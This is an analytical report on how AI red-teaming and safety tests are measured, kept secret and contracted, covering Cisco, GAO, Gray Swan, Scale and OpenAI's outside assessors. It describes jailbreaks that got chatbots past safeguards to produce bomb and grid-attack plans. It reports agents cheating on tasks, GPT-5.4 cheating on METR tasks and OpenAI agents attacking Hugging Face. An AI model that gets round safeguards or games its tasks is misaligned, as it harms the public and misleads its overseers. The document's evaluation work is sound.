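### When two rates may be compared

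Microsoft researchers Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that AI researchers often compare figures that measure different things, without noticing. They give the example of a drug trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new drug and 40% on the old one. The new drug looks better, but the comparison would be unfair if the first figure counted survival after two years and the second after three.

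Chouldechova and colleagues treat an observed attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which a tester should define before measuring it. The definition has to cover the range of harmful requests, the conditions the attacker works under, what counts as success, and how to combine several attempts into one verdict per request. The name "attack success rate" obscures this last choice, because the figure usually counts the attacker's goals, not individual attacks. They set two conditions for comparing rates: the underlying probabilities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must be a sound measurement of its own probability (measurement validity).

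Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence comes from a 2023 paper that reported attack success rates of 89% for its own jailbreaking method and 31% for a rival, both against a Llama 2 model. The new method had 392 outputs per request in which to succeed, and the rival had one. A request with a 1% chance of success per output would succeed at least once in 392 outputs about 98% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated much of the experiment, the success rate for a single output stayed near 20% in all but the most random settings, while the rate for the best of 49 outputs rose as the settings became more random.

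They also took 160 requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreaks and sampled 50 answers to each from a Llama 2 model, without using a jailbreak. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests, compared with 88% for the best jailbreak in the original study. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent effectiveness may have come from repetition.

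Measurement can go wrong even when two testers try to measure the same thing. Some of those 160 requests labeled harmful were harmless, such as a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. A model that answered it correctly would have raised its failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activity.

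A comparison can be unfair even when the same judge scores every model, because the judge may make different mistakes with different models. In a worked example, two models each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. It misses more successful attacks on one model and counts more failed attacks as successes on the other, so the reported rates are 46% and 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which the choice of judge reversed a ranking. Under a rule-based judge, an attack succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under an AI judge, the figures were 64% and 36%.

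Cisco's table is reasonably coherent, because one team apparently used the same algorithm, requests and scoring method for every model. That is better than taking rates from five different papers. But an algorithm that adapts to each reply may make more attempts against one model than another. Cisco also attributed o1's resistance to its "model guardrails" and did not say whether R1 ran with any comparable protection. If it didn't, the table partly compares an unprotected model with a protected product.

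The validity of Cisco's measurement is hard to assess. Cisco wrote that every request got an "affirmative answer" from R1, which may mean only that the model did not refuse. A model can agree to help and then produce something useless. Reasoning models also tend to write a lot before they answer, and HarmBench reports that measured success rates fell as outputs grew longer. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that judges make different mistakes on longer text. Cisco did not report its judge's errors for each model.

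Despite these doubts, R1 was probably much easier than o1-preview for this attacker to break, because no ordinary judging error would turn 26% into 100%, particularly with people checking. The finer rankings are not reliable, and o1-preview's 26% might have risen considerably with more attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often can't fix these problems afterwards unless they logged the experiment in great detail. Cisco could have settled many of them, without revealing any attack wording, by publishing a log that lists the model, HarmBench request number, attempt number and judge's verdict for each attempt.

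### GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

News reports announced that government investigators had drawn "viable" attack plans from leading chatbots, including Claude and ChatGPT. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) published the test in November 2026 in its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which Senator Maggie Hassan had requested. GAO is a third-party tester in the strict sense, since it works for the US Congress and no AI developer hired it.

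GAO chose two scenarios with the help of experts, one involving a bomb and the other an attack on the electrical grid. It picked Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini because usage statistics showed they were the four most popular platforms as of April 2026. It randomly assigned each platform to one scenario and to a letter from A to D, and reported the results by letter. Each platform took less than 12 hours to produce information that GAO considered sufficient to plan and carry out an attack.

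Every platform refused requests, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but GAO got around these safeguards with what it called common techniques. Investigators then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. This was a more demanding standard than checking whether a model had refused, so each of GAO's four successes is more informative than any one of Cisco's 50.

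The public knows how GAO chose the platforms and scenarios, when it ran the tests, roughly how long they took and how it checked the answers, but not which platform produced which plan. GAO redacted specific results and information about the models to prevent misuse, and shared its findings with the companies on request, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring.

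Outsiders can't reproduce the test on that basis. The companies might be able to rerun parts of it, but if a model now refused, that could mean their fixes had worked, so it wouldn't show that GAO had been wrong. A team with suitable experts could attempt a replication with its own scenarios and methods, but it would have to handle dangerous material and would probably redact its results too.

The results don't show which company has the best safeguards. ABC News reported that GAO tested each platform only once. Each scenario covered two platforms, so a difference between them could easily come from the scenario, the investigator or luck. Four successes out of four also don't give a useful attack success rate. The interval would run from about 40% to 100%, compared with 93% to 100% for Cisco's 50 out of 50, and GAO did not draw its scenarios at random from all possible attacks.

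GAO did not need a rate to support its main claim, that people can misuse these platforms to plan attacks. It acknowledged that the information was not new, but its second claim, that the platforms assembled it "within hours, rather than weeks or months", had weaker support. Measuring how much time a chatbot saves would require a comparison group of people doing the same task without one.

### One failure and many refusals

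A single failure that another team can reproduce proves that the system can fail, without a random sample or confidence interval. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red teaming from their criticism and call it a kind of "existence proof". To reproduce the failure, the second team needs the kind of record that RockCyber recommends for each finding, and a definition of failure clear enough that both teams would agree on whether the output counts. It should also run the attack several times, since an attack that works once in 20 attempts is still a real failure. Neither Cisco nor GAO published this much detail, so in both cases readers have to trust the tester that the failures happened.

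One failure does not show how often the system fails, how hard the attack was to find, or whether a later version has the same weakness. Answering those questions requires an attack success rate, which has all the difficulties described above.

A low attack success rate cannot prove that a system is safe. If a model resists all 50 requests in a test, the 95% interval for its true failure rate still extends to about 7%. A tester would need nearly 37,000 independent attempts with no failures to bring the upper limit down to one in 10,000. If the true rate were at that limit, a million hostile attempts would still produce about 100 successes.

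Real attackers would probably succeed more often than this arithmetic implies, because it assumes that their attempts resemble the tester's. The tester reports an average over many attacks, most of which fail. Attackers can drop the ones that fail and share and reuse the ones that work. FAR.AI found in *Security Stress Test* that a jailbreak already public for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked on the new model without any changes. A test that happened to omit that jailbreak could have reported a much lower rate, even though anyone who knew the jailbreak could still have used it.

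## Gray Swan's public scores from private test questions

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh start-up that sells red teaming to AI developers, keeps a running scoreboard called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, whereas Cisco and GAO each published a single test. At the start of December 2026, the tracker had 17 benchmarks and 78 reports, one for each model. Anyone can read the scores, but the firm keeps the questions private "so they stay out of training data".

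Many of the attacks come from the Arena, the online platform where Gray Swan runs its prize contests. The firm hides the models' names from the contestants. Since September 2024 it has held 19 contests, collected 8.5 million conversations with 147 models and paid out more than $1 million. Its own researchers write the benchmarks and run them on new models. Gray Swan says it publishes every result, which would avoid the usual problem of start-ups announcing only the failures.

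### What the scores mean

The Chemical Misuse Safeguards benchmark tests whether jailbreaks, some in one message and some spread over several, can get a model to help with chemical weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7%. The score is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so 1.4% means about one success in 70 attempts. An attacker who keeps trying may be far more likely to succeed.

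The Reward Hacking benchmark measures how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, with no attacker involved. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 18.6% and GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%. An average near 20% could come from an agent that always cheats in five scenarios and never in the other 20, or from one that cheats occasionally in all of them. A company that wants to use the agent for one particular job would need to know which is true.

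In the latest contest, from 16 to 27 November, break rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The tracker's contest totals count each user message as an attempt, whereas an attempt on the chemical benchmark can presumably include several messages.

An attack success rate can differ several times over depending on what is counted as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes an earlier Gray Swan contest in which 464 people held 271,588 chats with 13 models and submitted 67,634 attacks for scoring, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was 3.2% per chat or 12.8% per submission.

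Outsiders can check a fair amount. Gray Swan publishes a description of its method with the results and gives the unit and measurement date for each score. It also lets anyone reuse the data behind its charts, keeps a public log of changes and invites people to report errors. A team with its own attacks could test whether the models rank in roughly the same order, though few teams could safely do this for chemical weapons.

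Without the questions and answers, outsiders can't tell whether a question was really harmful, whether the judge marked the answer correctly, or whether the attacks happened to suit one model better than another. They also can't confirm that Gray Swan publishes every result, because only Gray Swan knows which tests it ran. The tracker's coverage is also uneven, with chemical scores for 54 models but reward-hacking scores for 20, and 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra but eight for Gemini 4 Neon.

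### Who pays Gray Swan

Several of the developers that Gray Swan grades also support it. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release. Its largest contest, which began in October 2026, offered $300,000 in prizes sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Reflection AI also entered its own model, Beam, in that contest, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). For an earlier contest with the UK AI Security Institute, Gray Swan thanked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers for helping to raise the prize pool to $171,800.

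Gray Swan is not clearly a second-party or third-party tester, because it chooses what goes into the tracker but also works for companies whose models appear there. Those companies' support evidently hasn't led to good scores for all of them, since Google DeepMind's latest models did much worse than OpenAI's on the benchmarks above.

Gray Swan also sells training that makes open-weight models harder to misuse. On 2 December it added results for a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". If the label means that Gray Swan modified that version, the firm is scoring its own product with questions that nobody else can see.

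A list of a tester's sponsors doesn't show how heavily the tester depends on them. Transluce, a nonprofit tester, discloses its funding figures in its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing directly from AI developers and had carried out no paid evaluations.

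Paying clients can check much more than the public can. Gray Swan's sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers them reproducible transcripts, severity judgments and raw data on every attempt in private red teaming. Gray Swan can evidently produce the records an outsider would need to look for mistakes.

### Scale AI's cyber study

Scale AI, the data-labelling firm in which Meta holds 49%, gave less detail about the models it tested. Its staff wrote 1,849 single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for persuading a model to cooperate. In September 2026 they put these prompts to six models. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the worst model, which has open weights, produced a violation on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier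 model stayed under 16%, and the two best models were under 1%.

An AI judge counted a response as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. Under Scale's fuller scoring system, graders separately judge what the user wanted and how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm. They judge the user's intent before they see the response, because a harmless reply can make a malicious request look innocent. The two judgments together set the severity. Working code that scans for weaknesses is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own program, and a critical one if the user named a target. A model can also fail by refusing a legitimate request.

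This is a more careful definition of failure than counting refusals. But the headline figures are given without model names, so a reader can't test the same six models with new prompts and compare the results. Scale described its prompts and scoring rules, which would help another firm design a similar test. To check the 44% figure, that firm would need the prompts themselves, the judge's instructions and the model's name.

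With 1,849 prompts, random variation matters less than the judge's errors and the choice of prompts. The 44% comes from single messages and an AI judge, but Oathout and colleagues also recommend testing a model as a coding agent and having cyber experts assess what it builds. The result fits the general view that open-weight models refuse less, but with six unnamed models it can't show that open weights explain the gap. Scale does this kind of work for AI developers, so some of the six may belong to its clients.

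### Four reasons for secrecy

Gray Swan says it keeps its test questions private to avoid contamination. A model trained on the questions may score well on them and still fail on similar ones. A developer could also train on known questions deliberately. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game. These risks justify withholding questions that are still in use from developers, and also from the public, because developers train on public text. That justification ends once the tester retires the questions.

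The objection is that a tester can hide its questions from everyone except the developer, which has the most reason to want them. To test a closed model, the tester normally sends the questions to the developer's own servers, where the developer could record them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, cite this risk as the reason that OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, and not on the version its organisers fully withhold. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises a commitment whose signatories agree not to undermine outside evaluations by storing or analysing testers' inputs, but testers have to trust the signatories to keep it.

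Gray Swan uses its contests both to offer developers a "continuous stream of adversarial findings" for safety training and as a source of attacks for its tests. Even if no test question leaked, a client's model could therefore have been trained on attacks very similar to those in the tests when a rival's model had not.

Misuse is a stronger reason, at least for the worst harms. A working attack and the answer it produces could both help a criminal. The tester should keep both from the public but give the attack to the developer straight away so that the developer can fix the weakness. Avoiding contamination, however, requires telling the developer nothing. A tester can meet both needs by keeping separate sets of attacks, one for scoring and one for disclosure.

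It is harder to settle how long this secrecy should last. It may need to continue after a model is repaired, because FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek showed that an old public jailbreak can work unchanged on a model's successor. Answers that explain how to make a weapon may never be safe to publish. The objection is that vendors also use the argument for secrecy to withhold harmless information, such as the number of attempts or the judge's error rate. Publishing even the wording of milder attacks may add little to what criminals already have, because, as Oathout and colleagues point out, attackers can turn to open-weight models that answer freely.

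Client confidentiality protects different facts. The bank in the earlier example would not want strangers to read its chatbot's instructions or its customers' data, and a developer would not want rivals to learn about an unreleased model. Kahn reports that Gray Swan runs private contests for developers, some on models without their usual safeguards, and that participants sign nondisclosure agreements. Bucknall and colleagues list other information a developer may want to hide even from its tester, including the weights, the training data, the sampling method and the design of the safeguards. Some of this information no longer needs to be secret once the product launches, but some, such as customers' data, still does.

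A client can use the same confidentiality to hide an embarrassing result, and contracts often allow this. The case for secrecy also weakens once the client publishes the result. A developer that advertises a low failure rate is relying on the test, so it can hardly object if readers ask which model version was tested. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would let outsiders match a tested model to a released one without revealing anything about its design.

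Vendors also have trade secrets. Gray Swan has trained an attacking model on the strategies people used in its contests, and a rival with a copy could sell the same service without paying for the contests. This justifies keeping the model from competitors while it gives the vendor an advantage, but not from a reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement. It also gives little reason to hide the definition of a successful attack.

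Secrecy about methods also protects vendors whose methods are poor, which is how careful firms lose business to careless ones in Akerlof's market. Buyers can partly get around this by testing the vendors' tools. *GreyZone* (2026) ran four automated red-teaming services, including Promptfoo, against ten applications with 46 planned attack scenarios, and checked the applications themselves for evidence that an attack had worked. Together the four services covered only 18 of the scenarios. The project said it was releasing the benchmark and all its materials. Buyers can learn from such a comparison without seeing inside any vendor's tool.

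### Checking a test that stays secret

A tester can prove some things about a secret test without publishing it. The simplest way is to publish a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of the test file before running the test. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single letter of the file changes the string, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly find another file that produces the same string. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the string and confirm that the tester didn't swap or drop questions after seeing the results.

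The fingerprint has to come from a modern hash function. Gray Swan's contest used MD5 to remove duplicate attacks, which is fine for that purpose, but people can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. The tester should also add random text to the file so that nobody can confirm a guess at its contents. Even then, the fingerprint doesn't check the judge, the quality of the questions or the developer's access to them. A tester could also prepare ten test sets, publish ten fingerprints and report the most convenient result, unless it had to state in advance which set it would use.

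**A random sample.** An outsider can judge the quality of a secret set by reading part of it. Suppose a reviewer draws 50 questions at random and finds no faults, such as a harmless question labelled harmful or an answer marked wrongly. If 6% of the whole set had faults, the chance of drawing 50 clean questions would be 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%. The reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 6%. (The two-sided interval used for Cisco's test would put the limit at 7%.)

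That limit is about four times GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical score of 1.4%, so faulty questions could account for the entire score if they were harmless ones that the model rightly answered. Bringing the limit below 1% would take a sample of about 300 questions with no faults, roughly a sixth of a set the size of Scale's. A tester that publishes the sample also has to replace those questions.

The reviewer, not the tester, must control which questions are sampled. The tester should publish a fingerprint of the full question set beforehand so that it can't remove or fix bad questions before the review. The sample still can't reveal faults that the reviewer fails to recognise. For example, a flawed chemistry question may look reasonable to anyone but a chemist. A sample of good questions also doesn't show that the full set covers the dangers that matter.

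Once a tester replaces a benchmark, it can publish the old questions, the answers and the judge's verdicts, apart from anything still dangerous, so that readers can check every score the benchmark produced. Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark has reached version 2.0, so the firm presumably has an older version it could release. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes an earlier Gray Swan contest, already mentions adding attacks from the public to open benchmarks. However, readers cannot learn anything certain about the new questions from the old ones, and by the time the old ones are published, the developer may have withdrawn the models that answered them.

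A second team can rerun the current test if the tester shares its materials under a confidentiality agreement. If Scale gave a rival its prompts, judge and model names, and the rival also got about 44%, it would have reproduced the result in the ACM's sense. The rival would also repeat any mistakes in the prompts or the judge, so it should mark a sample of answers itself. The public would still have to trust the second team and would want to know who paid it. Anthropic favours a broader version of this idea. It says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it instead gives outside evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions.

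### Hiding the test and the model from each other

Confidential reruns still require one party to trust another with a secret. Bucknall and colleagues argue that outside testing needs to protect both sides, and that existing arrangements mostly neglect the tester. Let *P*ₘ be the developer's private information and *R*ₑ the information the tester needs from the developer. A privacy problem exists if these sets overlap (*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅). The tester also has private information, *P*ₑ, and the developer may need some information, *R*ₘ, from the tester. If these sets overlap too (*P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅), the privacy problem is *mutual*.

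Testers and developers need to trust each other. A tester may need a version of the model without safeguards, which the developer is reluctant to share. The developer may want to see the questions its model failed, which the tester can't reveal without spoiling the test.

Secure computing may solve more of the problem. In one design, the developer loads its encrypted model, and the tester its encrypted questions and judge, into a sealed part of a chip. The chip runs the test, releases only the score and signs a statement of which programs it ran. Cryptographic methods can compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, so nobody has to trust the chip's maker, but they are slow and expensive for large models.

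A sealed test can still be a bad one, because the chip runs whatever questions it is given, even harmless ones, and can't check the judge's quality. Its signed statement can identify the model that took the test, but someone still has to confirm that customers get the same model. The arrangement works best for fixed questions and automated attackers, because a human red teamer has to read each reply before choosing the next attack and so learns something about the model.

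### Matching the claim to the disclosure

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues at the University of Oxford (2026) propose that NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, limit what authors may conclude from secret tests. They complain of an "evidential inversion", in which the safety claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce. As evidence, they cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gave the industry an average score of 40 out of 100 and found that no major developer adequately disclosed the overlap between training and test data.

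The rule would apply to papers that use their results to argue that a powerful model is safe enough, falls below a danger threshold or has adequate safeguards. A paper that merely reported a benchmark score would escape it. Authors would list each safety claim, the materials needed to check it and the remaining uncertainty. They would also have to state which version of the model they tested and which safeguards were switched on. Each claim would then fall into one of three tiers:

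| Tier | Who can examine the test | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, with the prompts, code, scoring rules and model version | An ordinary empirical claim |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors, while the public gets a summary and the reasons for redactions | A strong but qualified claim |
| Restricted | Nobody outside, though the authors explain why | Context only, not a claim that a model is below a threshold or fit for release |

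In an invented paper that Vishwarupe and colleagues use as an example, researchers test whether a model helps people make weapons, using 2,400 secret prompts, and show the materials to the panel. They also report that the model's refusal rate on a public set rose from 71% to 94%, which anyone can check. Finally, they mention that 90 days of monitoring found no increase in incidents, but they share no records, so the observation can't count as grounds for release. The example also exposes a weakness, because the researchers admit that they never estimated their judge's error rate, yet the claim is in the controlled tier. A panel's approval would mean little unless the panel rejected such a claim or at least weakened it.

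The conference would start with a checklist in the first year. In the second year, a panel of five to seven academics and staff from government AI institutes would review at most five papers. In the third year, the conference would add labels showing each paper's tier and penalties for authors who misclassified their claims.

One objection is that some tests are too dangerous to share. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that experts already review patients' records and classified research in confidence, and that authors who can't show their evidence even to such experts should claim less. This seems right, because a good reason for keeping a test secret doesn't make its result more convincing to people who can't see the test.

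They also consider the objection that a model may behave differently in use than under test, so reproducing the test would prove little. They reply that stating the test conditions at least lets readers see how the test differs from actual use, which is a modest answer but enough to support a reporting rule.

The panel is a more serious problem because few people have the expertise, and many of them have worked with the developers. The proposal would exclude anyone who had collaborated with the authors in the previous five years. Applying this rule strictly could rule out much of the pool, since even the UK's AI Security Institute has run contests with Gray Swan that developers co-sponsored. But a looser reading would leave the panel open to the influence it is supposed to prevent.

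Critics may also say that developers don't need NeurIPS and would publish elsewhere to avoid the rule. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that developers want the legitimacy of peer review, which may be true for research papers but is less true for red teaming. Cisco, Promptfoo and Scale all published their results on their own websites, and Gray Swan's sales page offers developers findings they can cite in a "model card", another name for a system card. A conference rule would apply to few of these claims, but developers could also use the tiers outside conferences by printing one beside each safety claim in their system cards.

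## What outside testers may see and publish at OpenAI and Anthropic

An outside group that tests an unreleased model first signs a contract with the developer, and that contract largely determines what readers can later check. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from several such contracts in an appendix. OpenAI calls these testers third parties, but the contracts use the word "Supplier", which is more accurate because a tester that accepts OpenAI's money is strictly a second party.

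### The 2025 contract terms

OpenAI's confidential information includes the tester's "Work Product", which presumably means the prompts, logs and results the tester creates for the job. The tester must keep this material in "strict confidence" and, apart from some research uses, may use it only to work for OpenAI. Without OpenAI's consent, a second team can't get the prompts, so it can't reproduce the test. Material the tester can show it already had is exempt, so a group that brings an existing benchmark has more freedom than a red teamer who writes new attacks for the job.

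The tester may use its work for research, teaching and academic publication, but not commercially. That suits a nonprofit better than a vendor, which sells similar attacks to many clients. A vendor that signed these terms could not develop attacks for OpenAI and then sell a test of Anthropic's models that used them. Readers therefore lose the fairest comparison, which uses the same attacks on every model. A nonprofit has a similar difficulty, because sending its prompts to a rival's servers would disclose them.

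The tester also needs OpenAI's written approval to publish anything. The excerpts set no deadline for an answer and no limit on the grounds for refusal. A reader of one reassuring study can't tell whether OpenAI refused approval to publish another.

The rule on unreleased models probably keeps the most information from the public. Results from a model stay confidential if OpenAI has not released that version by the proposed publication date. If a tester attacks one version in March and OpenAI releases only a later version in May, the tester still cannot publish the March results in June unless OpenAI agrees. This is common, because OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5, including some with fewer safeguards.

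Outsiders don't have the models, so they couldn't rerun those tests, but they could still learn from the numbers. Under this rule, they may see only the results with safeguards, without the comparison CSET recommended.

One excerpt is less restrictive, and its different vocabulary suggests that it comes from a separate agreement. It lets a researcher publish noncommercial results from the public version of a model without asking permission. It also ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but OpenAI may have retired the model by then.

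Finally, the contract's terms are confidential, so a tester bound by this clause could publish an approved report but could not say what it had agreed to to get access. OpenAI partly solved this problem by printing the excerpts, but readers still don't know which terms applied to which tester.

A tester under these terms can still repeat its own test, and another team could try to replicate it if the approved report gives enough detail.

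### OpenAI's reasons, and who pays

OpenAI argues that confidentiality makes deeper access possible. A tester that signs a nondisclosure agreement can use models without safeguards and read internal results that OpenAI would not show the public. OpenAI reviews drafts to protect that information and catch factual errors. It has approved reports by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; and the security firm Irregular. The approval rule therefore allows some publication, but these three reports don't show how many OpenAI refused or changed.

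Sometimes OpenAI asks outsiders to review a test rather than run one themselves. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss model, OpenAI retrained the model to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment and expertise to repeat that work. Outside reviewers examined the method and evidence and recommended changes. OpenAI published which changes it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. These reviewers can find weaknesses in the method, but they depend on OpenAI for the data.

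OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and some decline. It states that payment is never "contingent on the results". This policy removes the most direct incentive to write a favorable report, but assessors who hope to be hired again still have a reason to write one.

### What a good report should contain

The contract determines whether a report is published. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends that testers state which kind of claim they are making: what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards hold, or how several models compare. They should also identify the exact system they tested, including its safeguards and its "harness", the software that gives a model tools and memory. The playbook also recommends reporting the number of attempts, the time, the cost, and the checks for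 faulty questions, test contamination and cheating.

Two examples involving OpenAI show why details such as token budgets and the handling of cheating matter. When the UK AI Security Institute raised a model's budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After human reviewers found that the model had cheated on some tasks, the estimate fell to about six hours.

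A test reported with all this information would be much easier to replicate than Cisco's test of DeepSeek or Scale's cyber study. But OpenAI makes the disclosures "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", so the playbook doesn't override the contract. The playbook also addresses only outside testers, and OpenAI left out some of the same details when it announced GPT-Red two months later.

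OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessments in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan for outsiders to examine the company's safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, and it consists of specific claims that evidence can test. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports the claims and whether staff kept to the safety case's conditions.

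Under these principles, developers get time to fix problems before publication and may request redactions. This delay is reasonable if publishing a problem would help an attacker, though outsiders may then be retesting a changed system, as with GAO's chatbot tests. Allowing developers to request redactions seems less restrictive than requiring their written approval, as in 2025, but the difference depends on what happens when a tester refuses a request.

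### Four pilots inside OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Their staff would work inside OpenAI as embedded assessors, outside testers with access to some of its internal systems.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had given the main reason for such an arrangement. Outsiders often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Some dangers arise earlier, while the developer is training the model or using it internally, and they depend on the company's controls as well as on the model. Apollo cited an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and argued that testing the final version could not have caught it.

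The terms of the four pilots differ, and some are clearer than others:

| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Research organisation | Company | Nonprofit | Nonprofit |
| Payment | — | — | — | None, but OpenAI covers computing and workspace |
| Duration | Four months, with six staff | Continuing collaboration | Two assessments planned | Six weeks from early December |
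| Access | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Model internals | Versions and records from one large training run | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts |
| Publication | Two reports, with possible redactions | Findings as the work proceeds | — | One report, with possible redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
| Who sees the full findings | — | Mainly OpenAI's researchers | — | The board's Safety and Security Committee |

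Goodfire's work is the least like an audit, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought it looked much like contract work, which seems right. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

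METR will first look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results. METR may set its own priorities within that run, including looking for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. This gives it considerably more freedom than a tester whose client supplies a list of questions. But METR can't show that other runs were free of bad behaviour by examining only this one.

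Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* shows how much a tester can now reveal about its contract. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. It controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees the text in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. No outside body settles disagreements, which can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take concerns to the committee directly.

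Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. This restriction is similar to the 2025 rule on unreleased models. The committee will receive those results in full, so they may influence OpenAI, but the public will have to judge the company's safety from released models alone.

### Apollo's right to describe its limits

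According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo negotiated what it calls "meta-transparency" rights with OpenAI, which allow it to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Under the 2025 clause that made a contract's terms confidential, a tester might have had to omit those conditions and limitations.

The right to say what it was not shown matters most when a tester finds no problem. Suppose a tester asks for the records of ten training runs, gets three and finds no problem in them. It might otherwise report only that result, but the right lets it add that it did not see the other seven, which would make the result much less reassuring to a reader.

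OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, even if it supports a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

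Apollo has already used this freedom. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, so Apollo might be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. Readers therefore have reason to attribute an inconclusive report to limited access rather than take it as mild reassurance.

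### The promise of employee-level access

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Anthropic had already announced a similar plan. Critics say the pilots fall well short of this. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had narrow access and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

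Transluce agreed about the label and wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but concluded that they did not fulfil Altman's pledge.

OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list, and they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors had deep access to the tools and models most relevant to the claims they were testing. OpenAI also says the pilots fulfill its commitments under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz found this plausible.

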